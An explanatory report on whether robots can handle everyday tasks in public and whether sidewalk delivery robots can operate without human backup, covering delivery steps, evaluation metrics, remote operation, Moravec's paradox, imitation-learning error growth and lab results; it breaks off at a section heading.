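# Can robots do the simplest everyday tasks in public places, and can delivery robots work without human backup?

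## The question and the steps of one delivery

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries food or parcels to a customer, mostly along footpaths at about walking pace. Uber describes its Uber Eats robots as electric, with a speed of 3 to 5 mph and a locked, insulated compartment that typically holds about six pizzas. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards body, places them in a wider class of "public-area mobile robots", ground devices that travel on shared public paths without visible human help. Because it excludes only visible help, this definition allows for a person controlling the robot remotely.

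Can a robot do the small physical tasks that any courier does in a public place, such as opening an unfamiliar door or getting around a blocked sidewalk? And could a delivery service run with no human backup, meaning nobody on standby to steer a robot remotely, answer its requests or go out and fetch it? The questions are connected because if a robot can't do one of these tasks, somebody has to do it or the service has to avoid it.

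### One order, step by step

Take a bag of noodles going from a restaurant to a third-floor flat half a mile away, carried by a person on foot.

1. Collect the bag. Uber has its couriers match the name and order number in the app against the order before they leave, which takes a glance. A robot doing the same would have to pick out the right bag on a crowded counter, read a label that may be creased or facing the wall, choose a grip on soft paper and keep the soup upright.

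2. Leave the shop. The courier edges past the queue and pushes the door with a shoulder, both hands being full. A robot has to locate the handle, work out whether to push or pull, apply enough force to beat the spring, and get its whole body through before the door swings back.

3. Follow the sidewalk. Few people would call this a task at all. The robot must keep track of its own position, tell paving from verge, driveway and road, and judge whether a crack or a slope will stop its wheels. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) lists pedestrian traffic, terrain, road conditions, obstacles and weather among the things that affect a trip, and most of them can change between two trips on the same afternoon.

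4. Pass people and obstacles. Two pedestrians avoid each other with a look and half a step. A robot has to detect each person, predict where each will be a moment later, and choose a path that leaves enough room. ISO's term for that room is "shy distance", a minimum gap that an authority sets. If a parked van fills the path, the courier steps into the road for a few metres; the robot must first settle whether it may.

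5. Cross a road. The robot needs a dropped kerb, a reading of the signal, an estimate of how fast the turning cars are coming, and enough time to reach the other side. The courier also catches a driver's eye.

6. Find the entrance. An address is a point on a map, and the point may sit on the wrong side of the building. The courier reads door numbers, checks the customer's note and looks for the door that other people use. The robot has to connect the same note to what its cameras show. Tang and Rege (2025), in *Engineering Autonomy for Local Commerce*, write about this stretch as the "last ten feet" problem. They run robot development at the delivery company DoorDash, and their examples of hard cases include a child's bike left in a driveway and a dog wandering by the front door.

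7. Get through the gate, door, lift or stairs. Urban@UW's *How the Urban Freight Lab seeks to fix the last 50 feet* (2019) lists loading docks, security desks, elevators, stairs and hallways between a courier and the recipient. A robot would need a way to call the lift, share it with strangers, recognise the right floor and, where there is no lift, climb.

8. Hand over. The courier gives the bag to whoever answers, or hangs it on the handle because the note asked for that. The robot has to establish that it has reached the right person, release the right order and confirm that the food has gone.

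9. Recover when something goes wrong, which can interrupt any of the other steps. If nobody answers, Uber's couriers call, start a countdown in the app and end the delivery when it runs out. For a shut footpath or a split bag no app has a script, and people improvise. A robot must first detect that there is a problem.

Much of this list is so easy for people that they don't notice doing it. But how easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

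Getting through the building can take most of the delivery time. The Urban Freight Lab, a research group in Seattle, timed deliveries in that city's 62-storey Municipal Tower. Clearing security took 12% of the total time, and looking for tenants and riding the freight elevator took 61%. These shares come from a very tall office building and will not carry over to a suburban house. A robot also needs time to get back to the street and on to its next order. *Delivery Process for an Office Building in Seattle* (2023) lists exiting as one of three main activities, alongside entering and delivering.

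Companies have given several of these steps to restaurant staff and customers. In Uber's robot service, the robot waits outside for up to ten minutes while restaurant staff bring the bag out and load it, and the customer unlocks the lid with a phone. Customers usually have to handle any stairs too, because neither Serve Robotics' sidewalk robots nor DoorDash's robot, Dot, can climb them, according to PYMNTS's *Physical AI's Biggest Challenge Is the Last 50 Feet*. This is a reasonable way to build a business, but it means that robot and courier deliveries can involve different amounts of work, so any comparison of the two has to start from which steps the robot had to do.

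### The robot's program and the places where it works

ISO traces mobile robots to the 1950s, when automated guided vehicles followed magnets or similar guides along fixed paths, in workplaces that the owner could arrange to suit them. A street is an unstructured environment, where nobody has arranged things for the robot and objects, people and conditions change without warning. The people there are also, in ISO's words, "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained". A city cannot train its pedestrians to keep clear of a robot's lane, as a warehouse can train its staff.

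A robot policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy that follows spoken or written instructions as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁].

At time t the robot has camera images I, an instruction in words ℓ, and joint readings q. From these the policy, a neural network, produces a block A of the next H movements. If the robot makes 50 small movements a second and H is 50, one pass through the network determines its movements for the next full second. If a door starts to close during that second, the robot will not react until it computes a new block. Some robots also have a planner, which *Physical AI* (2026) separates from the policy. The planner proposes a subgoal such as "reach the far kerb", and the policy produces the movements.

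A vision-language-action model is a policy made by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to output movements. Developers hope that general knowledge, such as what an intercom looks like, will carry over to a robot that has seen few intercoms. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2025) include only models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes language models that pick from a set of ready-made skills. Delivery robots can use other designs. Tang and Rege describe Dot's software as a combination of deep learning, which interprets how other road users behave, and a search algorithm that serves as a safety net.

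Transfer means doing a learned task with objects or in places that were not in the training data. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sort the possible changes by whether they alter the picture the robot starts from, the wording of the instruction, or the movements an expert would make. The same sorting applies to a door. A new coat of paint changes only the picture. A stiffer spring changes only the force required, which the camera cannot show. A round knob in place of a lever changes both the picture and the movement. Gao and colleagues count 22 kinds of change, so saying that a robot "generalises" means little without saying which kind.

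The operating domain is the set of streets, weather, hours and speeds in which a robot has approval to work. Driverless car engineers call it the "operational design domain". ACT Research quotes the standard definition from the engineering society SAE, which is based on the conditions a system's makers designed it for. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) has published a vocabulary of variables so that companies can describe those limits to regulators and the public. The limits matter for reading any reliability figure, because a company can improve its figure either by improving the robot or by dropping difficult conditions, such as hilly streets and rainy evenings.

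A silent failure is an error that the robot does not detect, so it neither stops nor asks for help. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, who teaches engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, described a car that should have called for assistance but does not, and "is driving confused without realizing it". *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows why one alarm will not catch every failure. Some failures look erratic because the robot's planned movements change abruptly, and a statistical check on those plans can flag them. In others, the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress. A robot waiting at the wrong door belongs in this second group. To detect these failures, the paper's monitoring system uses a second model to assess from video whether the task is advancing.

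### Once, reliably, anywhere

People often run together three claims about robots.

- The robot can do the task once.
- The robot can do it reliably in one place.
- The robot can do it wherever a person could.

A genuine video of a robot opening a door shows that it can do so once, but not how many attempts came before or whether someone had propped the latch.

Measuring a robot's reliability in one place requires counting its successes over many attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that measuring a single success rate takes about 100 real attempts, which reduces the worst-case margin of error to ten percentage points. The usual 95% formula gives about the same margin: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098. Ten points either way is still a wide margin for a service that makes thousands of trips.

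Repeating the same test more times does not show that a robot can work wherever a person could. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes this point about unseen objects, where what matters is how many different objects are tested. The same applies to doors and streets, so a hundred openings of one door count as a sample of one. The standard here is a person, and people fail too. Uber has a countdown timer because its couriers cannot always find the customer.

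### What the four measures count

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the whole task. Gao and colleagues define success as a function that takes everything that happened in an attempt as input and returns 1 or 0. The success rate is the strictest of the measures, but it is crude. *SPECOLA* (2026) cites the roboticist Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who complain that it gives little information about how well the robot did the job or how it failed.

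The success rate also depends on who sets up the test. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of tester: the people who had recorded the training demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the policy's developers. The developers learned from earlier runs where to place an object so that the robot would probably succeed, and kept placing it near there. Yakefu and colleagues write that, in their experience, the measured rate for the same policy, task and props can vary from 0% to 100%. To prevent this, they overlay a reference photograph on the live camera picture so that every tester starts from the same scene.

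Task progress gives partial credit for each step a robot finishes. For opening a drawer, Yakefu and colleagues award 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for moving the arm back. A robot that lines up with the handle but cannot open the drawer scores 5 out of 10 and fails. One that opens the drawer but does not move its arm back scores 9 and succeeds, because the last step is optional. Partial credit also saves laboratory time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison between policies that needs 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring and 18 with graded scores. But the measure can overstate how well a robot serves a customer, since a robot that delivers noodles to the wrong floor can still score highly.

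Delivery companies tend instead to report the completion rate, which is the share of dispatched deliveries that arrive. This rate includes deliveries where a human helped, so it does not by itself measure what the robots did alone.

An intervention is any occasion when a person helps or corrects the robot during its work. This includes a passer-by lifting a stuck robot over a kerb, even if the company never learns of it. A count of interventions needs a denominator, such as deliveries, kilometres or hours. It also needs a rule about size, because one tap on "proceed" and twenty minutes of remote steering can each be counted as one intervention.

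Suppose a delivery robot must follow the sidewalk, avoid obstacles, cross a road, find the address and unlock for the customer. It stalls at the crossing, a remote operator steers it across, and the rest of the delivery goes well.

| Measure | Score for this trip |
|---|---|
| Success without help | 0 of 1 |
| Task progress | 4 of 5 steps, or 2 of 5 if scoring stops when help arrives |
| Completion | 1 of 1 |
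| Interventions | 1 |

### Three ways to help a robot

In teleoperation, a distant person steers the robot directly. Buntz (2025), in *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*, describes pilots at Coco Robotics who watch camera feeds and take control at busy intersections, construction zones and awkward drop-offs. The British standards body, BSI (2023), uses the broader term "remote driving", which also counts someone who only watches from out of sight, ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention.

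In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests a route, but the robot still controls its own movements. BSI's definition excludes any immediate safety-critical action. AutoVision News gives an example from AVSC's guidance in which a car meets construction equipment in its lane and fresh lane lines that lead onto the shoulder, where it may not normally drive. The car sends its sensor data to an assistant, who confirms that it may follow the lines, and the car then drives itself round the equipment. The car has to request help, so an assistant who waits for requests will never see a silent failure, which produces none.

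Field rescue means that someone travels to the robot and frees, repairs or collects it. When DoorDash launched its Dot robot, Fortune (2025) reported that Dot had no remote operating capabilities, so DoorDash would have to send field staff if the robot ran into trouble. DoorDash's undated page *Meet Dot* mentions remote operators who can step in and a local team for problems they cannot resolve. DoorDash may have added the remote help after the launch.

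Public statements don't clearly distinguish these kinds of help. ISO's definition of a teleoperator covers anyone who oversees a remote vehicle and has some potential to guide it, "sometimes" including direct control. A company with few teleoperators may therefore still have many assistants or field staff.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why particular steps should be hard, but it cannot measure how often a given robot fails at them. Laboratory trials show what a robot can do at least once and, with enough repetitions, how reliably it does it in that room. Tests in unfamiliar homes and on sidewalks the robot has not seen most directly test whether it can work wherever a person could, though the number of homes and streets limits how far the results generalize. Fleet figures cover far more trips than any laboratory can run, but the companies choose where and under what conditions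 the robots operate, and help is usually available. Incident reports and street observation can reveal failures that no robot flagged, but they rarely show how many trips went without incident. Company disclosures and interviews with remote operators show how much of the work people still do, which would have to fall to zero for a service to run without human backup.

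## Theory: why tasks easy for people are hard for robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could already play checkers or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has had about a billion years to improve the parts of the brain that sense and move but, by his estimate, less than 100,000 years to work on abstract thought. People therefore see and walk with so little noticeable effort that they assume these tasks are simple, while arithmetic feels hard because the brain has had much less time to evolve for it.

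Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a related point two years earlier in *The Society of Mind*, that people are least aware of what their minds do best. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had written in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A programmer can only write down rules that somebody knows, and nobody knows how they judge when a sticking door is about to give. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot policies, compares the problem to teaching the violin. An expert's instructions get the student started, and the student learns the rest by practising. A robot is worse off, because "first pick up the knife" assumes a skill that it doesn't have.

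Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a clear example of Moravec's pattern. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at locating the cats only in the 2010s. But Erdil's general claim is weaker than Moravec's. He writes that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines, not that one is the reverse of the other.

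The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, pointing out that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Researchers instead discuss the interesting cases, skipping tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups produces a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, whatever the full sample looks like. Narayanan also offers computer vision as a counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated largely from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. He concludes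 that it is false comfort to assume robotics must stay hard.

This objection counts against the paradox as a general law, but not against the narrower observation that opening doors and carrying bags are easy for people and have been hard for robots for decades. The vision example is stronger evidence against the evolutionary explanation. Seeing is among the oldest animal skills, yet machines learned much of it within a few years, once researchers had the right hardware and enough examples.

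### How much practice an easy skill takes

Adults walk with little apparent effort because they practised as infants, though they no longer remember it. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* multiplied these figures by six to get 14,208 steps and 102 falls a day. Beginners fall more often than this average. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, give 32 falls an hour for 12-month-olds who have only just started walking, or about one fall every 45 steps.

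Their review also reports that infants who have learned to judge drops and slopes as crawlers must learn again when they start to walk. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers can tell a drop they can manage from one they can't to within a centimetre. New walkers of the same age step straight off a 90 cm drop in half of the trials, and an experimenter has to catch them. Some new walkers, placed at the top of a steep slope in their old crawling position, stand up, walk over the edge and fall. A robot policy trained to handle kerbs on one set of wheels may likewise have to learn again on another.

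The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Infants hardly ever walk in straight lines. They curve, stop, double back and step sideways, even on open floor. In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) tested whether this helps by using the paths of 15 infants as a one-hour training course for simulated football-playing robots. Other teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares. Across 1,000 simulated matches per pairing, the team trained on infant paths consistently beat the others. In a second tournament, robots trained on the most varied infant paths did better than those trained on less varied ones. The robots started with a working walking program and training adjusted only 25 of its settings, so they were not learning to walk from nothing. Still, the results suggest that practising on one door a thousand times would prepare a robot poorly for a different door.

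### Is the missing ingredient data?

Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the web. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because everyone knows how and partly because nobody could explain it. On this view, scrubbing is hard for a machine because there are no examples it can learn from, regardless of how old the skill is.

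The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025, collected by people repeatedly steering robots through tasks, contained about one year of data. YouTube holds roughly 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem.

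Goldberg's estimate that a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years at current data-collection rates is a useful comparison but a poor forecast, because those rates change. Ambi Robotics, the parcel-sorting company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years, though all from a narrow range of tasks. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. An infant who practises walking six hours a day for a year gets about 2,200 hours of experience, equal to three months of continuous recording, but the infant starts with a body and brain that evolution has prepared for walking. If that inheritance replaces data that the infant would otherwise need, then Moravec's explanation and the data explanation overlap more than they seem to.

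The two explanations lead to different expectations. If skills are hard for robots because they are old in evolutionary terms, all the old skills should remain hard. If they are hard because robots lack training data, robots should become able to learn them in roughly the order in which people record them, and a policy already trained on many tasks should need little extra data for a new one. Physical Intelligence reports evidence for this last point. Its pre-trained policy averaged 52% success on a set of household challenges, while a version without the robot pre-training completed none. The company sells this approach, so independent tests carry more weight.

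If the data explanation is right, data from today's delivery fleets should make robots better at the parts of the job they already do. Every trip adds to the record of sidewalk driving, but a robot that waits outside while staff load it and the customer comes down to get the order collects no data on opening the restaurant door or climbing the stairs.

Goldberg's remedy is to get robots into paid work early by combining learning with older engineering methods, which use separate modules based on known geometry and physics that engineers can test individually. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, and Ambi both work this way, he says, and both have people who help when the machine can't cope. DoorDash's Dot uses a similar mix. In Goldberg and Euchner's January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg still argued that robotics lacks data, above all for handling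 objects.

### Or is it touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argued that companies planning to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people working with their hands are collecting the wrong data. Brooks has been building robots since the 1970s, and his companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Brooks says that engineers first put the signal into a helpful form in each of the successes that make this plan attractive. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models seem to show that a large enough network can learn from raw data, but engineers had already split sound into frequency bands, kept neighbouring pixels next to each other and broken text into tokens. They knew what to keep because people had long worked on recording and transmitting speech, pictures and writing in forms that others could understand. No such tradition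 exists for touch, and nobody has a good way to capture what a hand feels, store it and play it back. If skilled handling depends on touch, video leaves out something essential, no matter how much of it is used.

Two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University are part of the evidence that handling objects depends on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one. Brooks adds that the hairless skin of the hand contains about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

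The match film is good evidence that touch makes fine work faster and surer, but weaker evidence that the work is impossible without it. The film shows one person doing one task, and she did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, though, and the demonstrations used to train robots mostly don't record those sensations. Brooks says he isn't presenting a complete case.

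If Brooks is right, robots should be able to learn to fold towels from video, because a camera can see the grip and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. Tasks that depend on feeling a force or a slip should stay unreliable however much video a company collects. To show how far robot hands had to go, Brooks pointed to a list of everyday challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson. Three months later Physical Intelligence reported partial success on several of them, including tasks involving a self-closing door and a key, and credited robot data. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Brooks's argument. But the average success rate was only about half, so robots may still need a sense of touch to do these tasks reliably.

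None of this says much about rolling along a pavement. It concerns the bag, the lift button and the door.

### Why contact leaves so little room for error

A robot 60 cm wide driving down the middle of a 1.5 m sidewalk can drift 45 cm to either side before it leaves the path. Its cameras show the drift, so it can steer back, and an error of 5 cm does no harm.

Now suppose it has a gripper on a door handle. Once the two are in firm contact, an error of position turns into a force, roughly

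F = k × Δx,

where Δx is how far the gripper has gone wrong and k is the stiffness of the contact. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, which is an illustrative value, an error of 1 mm adds 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. An error of 1 cm adds 100 newtons. Holson guessed from videos that policies trained on demonstrations were working to within 1 to 3 cm, which is fine for a towel and could wrench a handle. Engineers can lower k with soft grippers and springy joints, though the robot then has less exact control over where its hand goes.

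Gripping adds a threshold. To hold a bag between two flat fingers, a robot has to press hard enough that friction carries the weight:

2μP ≥ mg.

Here P is the force from each finger, μ is the friction coefficient between finger and bag, and mg is the bag's weight. A 1 kg bag of noodles weighs 9.8 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 9.8 newtons, so a robot that presses with 10 will hold the bag. If steam from the soup dampens the paper and μ falls to 0.4, each finger needs 12.3 newtons, and the robot will drop the bag. The robot's camera can't detect this change in friction. A person's fingertips have receptors that detect the faint vibration when an object starts to slip, and the person tightens their grip before thinking about it. A robot could squeeze harder every time, but it would crush some bags.

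Goldberg uses the same physics to explain why simulation has helped some robots far more than others. Simulators can model flight and walking well enough that robots trained in them can fly, walk and even do backflips in the real world. Handling an object is harder to simulate because it depends on microscopic surface texture, tiny deformations and constantly changing contacts, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Moravec's explanation does not easily explain why walking has been easier for robots than handling objects. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any had hands that could turn a key, so if older skills were harder to build, walking should have been the harder problem.

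A delivery robot has little room for error in some places. It can tip if a wheel goes a few centimetres over a kerb, and at a crossing it has a margin of only seconds. Between these places are long stretches where it can make small errors and recover, while a gripper in contact with a heavy door has no such leeway.

### Ten steps in a row

Even a robot that is good at every step can be poor at the whole job. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then the chance of finishing is

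P = pⁿ.

If a trip has ten independent steps and a robot succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, of trips and fails on almost one in ten. To complete 99.9% of trips, it would have to succeed at each step with probability 0.999^(1/10), or about 99.99%. It would therefore have to fail at each step about a hundred times less often.

The steps of a real delivery are not independent, and this can make the overall success rate higher or lower than multiplication predicts. Rain can blur the cameras for a whole trip, causing several steps to fail on the same trip. In the extreme case, where ten 99% steps all fail on the same one trip in a hundred, the robot finishes 99% of trips. But a step can also succeed in a way that makes a later one fail, as when a robot grips a bag slightly off-centre and drops it at the kerb. Multiplication is exact only if each figure is the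 chance of success given the conditions the earlier steps left behind. Laboratory tests that reset the scene before every attempt produce higher success rates because they remove the effects of earlier steps.

Retrying a failed step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. If the robot notices the failure, can undo it and is as likely to succeed the second time, one retry raises the step's chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)².

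| Success at each step | Ten steps, one try each | Ten steps, one retry allowed at each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 99.9% |

The last row reaches 99.9% without any improvement in the underlying skill. People are reliable couriers in large part because they try again when something fails. They often fumble with doors, but nobody counts this as a failure if they then get through.

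But all three conditions have to hold. A robot can't put spilled soup back in the bowl, a locked door will still be locked on the second attempt, and a robot can't retry a failure it hasn't noticed. If the 99% robot detects only four in five of its failures, it finishes 97.9% of trips rather than 99.9%. Failed trips become about twenty times as common, and most of them fail without the robot noticing. For a service without human backup, improving failure detection could therefore help more than improving the robot's grip.

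### Errors that lead to more errors

Many robot policies learn by copying. In the simplest method, called behaviour cloning, a person demonstrates the task and the policy learns to predict what the person did in each situation. A good demonstrator rarely gets into trouble, so the demonstrations include few examples of situations such as having driven off the path. One small mistake can put the robot in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where the policy is more likely to make another.

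Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let T be the number of movements in the task and ε the chance that the policy errs in a situation from the demonstrations. Count each wrong movement as a cost of 1, and assume the worst, that after its first error the policy gets everything wrong until the end. An error at the start then costs T, an error one movement later costs T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

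εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

Doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the possible number of wrong movements. A robot that makes 50 movements a second for ten seconds (T = 500), with an error rate of one in 10,000, could make about 12.5 wrong movements on average. Over twenty seconds, it could make about 50. If each mistake stayed isolated, the averages would be 0.05 and 0.1.

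Quadratic growth is the worst case. Some problems reach it, so no one can prove a better general guarantee for this simple kind of copying. In many tasks, errors grow more slowly because the robot can often correct them, for example by steering back after drifting towards the verge.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses this problem with DAgger, a method that collects corrections from an expert. DAgger first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then lets the policy run, mistakes included, and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the policy reached. It adds those answers to the training data, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. The training data then includes examples of how to recover from the policy's own mistakes.

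The extra cost then grows in proportion to the task's length T, as uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations that the learned policies meet, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The expert has to be available for a number of training rounds that grows with the length of the task, the policy must be capable of learning the corrections, and u has to be small. It is small when a robot drifts 10 cm off line, since an expert can quickly correct that, but not when the robot drops the noodles, since an expert can't undo that. If u grows with T, the guarantee becomes quadratic in T again. Ross and colleagues demonstrated the method on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where conditions are very different from those on a wet street.

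Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from demonstrations alone can keep the growth of error linear in the length of the task. Their result requires a particular training loss, an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a single policy used throughout the task, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. Under those conditions, corrections from the expert bring no general advantage. In a simulated walking task, the researchers found that performance relative to the expert did not worsen as the task got longer.

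Robots have trouble meeting these conditions because their actions are continuous. A policy choosing between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, but one choosing a steering angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) proves that in such systems the error from copying can grow exponentially with task length, even when the system looks harmless. For example, if every movement enlarges the existing deviation by 5%, a 1 mm deviation becomes about 13 cm after 100 movements, or two seconds of work. The error doesn't have to grow this way, and it didn't in Foster's walking task, which also has continuous actions.

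Theory supports two ways to keep errors from building up. One is to have the expert demonstrate from a wide range of situations, which Simchowitz and colleagues show can prevent the build-up. This variety resembles the infants' wandering paths. The other is to commit to a block of movements at a time, as many vision-language-action models already do. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both. Longer blocks slow the robot's reactions, which is a drawback in public places.

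A delivery robot's remote operator is the person best placed to supply corrections once it is on the street, because the operator takes over in exactly the situations that the robot's own behaviour has produced. A company that removes its human backup therefore loses a source of training data as well as a rescue service. Even with operators, the corrections are incomplete. In DAgger, an expert labels every situation the policy reaches, but no operator steps in when a delivery robot fails silently, so those failures never enter the training data as mistakes.

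## Laboratory trials of single everyday tasks

Laboratories can collect expert corrections on purpose because people are there to watch the robots' attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence uses such corrections to turn a general vision-language-action model into a specialist at one job, such as making espresso.

### Fine-tuning a policy for one task

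The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot. People then steer the robot through the new task repeatedly, and the researchers train the model further to copy those recordings, a step called fine-tuning.

There is usually more than one good way to pick up a cup, and a network that averaged two of them might close its gripper on air. A technique called flow matching avoids this. During training, the computer blends a recorded block of movements a with random noise ω,

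a_η = ηa + (1 − η)ω, with η between 0 and 1,

and the network learns to estimate ω − a, the difference between the noise and the real movements. To act, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts its estimate in small steps until a usable block of movements remains. Different noise can lead to different grasps, but each run settles on one.

Copying can at best match the demonstrators, so the robot next practises by itself. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an expert takes over when things go wrong. The robot then learns from these scores, which is reinforcement learning. Every time step costs 1 point, success ends the attempt at no further cost, and failure costs a large penalty. From this record a second network learns to look at the camera images and estimate the score still to come, V. On a run heading for success, V is minus the number of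 steps left. The "advantage" of a stretch of N steps is

A = (points over those N steps) + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the second network estimates that the robot needs 400 more steps to finish an espresso, and 50 steps later it estimates 320. Then A = −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the estimate fell by 80 in only 50 steps. If the robot instead fumbles the cup in those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 600, A is −250.

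The researchers label each recorded movement "Advantage: positive" if A exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't, but they always label human corrections positive. During training, they give the model the label as an extra line of text. When the robot is working, they always give the model the positive label. This method lets the model learn from bad attempts as well as good ones.

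After this practice, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time at making a double espresso and at folding T-shirts and shorts, and about as often at the main stages of assembling boxes. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and the hardest laundry, and more than doubled the successful runs per hour. The company ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

Amin and colleagues also tried to eliminate a single recurring error. They laid one orange T-shirt flat in the same position every time and counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced upwards. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. They consider this relatively little data, which is true for a robot that folds shirts all day, but a courier robot could not practise 1,200 times at every front door.

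### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged other roboticists to complete 15 household tasks. He thought towel folding made existing methods look more capable than they were, and he picked tasks that demand more force, precision and finger control. An entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took.

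| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever ✓ |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt ✓ | Turn a sock inside-out ✓ | Hang a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window ✓ | Make a peanut butter sandwich ✓ | Use a key ✓ |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog poop bag ✓ | Peel an orange ✓ |
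| Wet work | Wipe a counter ✓ | Clean peanut butter off the gripper ✓ | Wash a greasy pan ✓ |

Physical Intelligence published its attempt three months later, showing the 11 tasks ticked in the table. The company doesn't count the orange as a success, because its robot needed a metal tool, which the rules forbid. The robot couldn't do the dress shirt task because its gripper is too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

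The company's policies completed the whole task in 52% of attempts on average, and average task progress was 72%. If a success counts as full progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average (0.20 / 0.48), which means many of them failed partway through. The 52% average could also come from a robot that nearly always wipes the counter but rarely gets through the door.

Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data. The comparison model without robot pretraining completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress, so that much new data was enough only when combined with pretraining. Physical Intelligence hadn't yet applied reinforcement learning to these tasks, so the 52% result isn't an upper limit.

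### The door and the key

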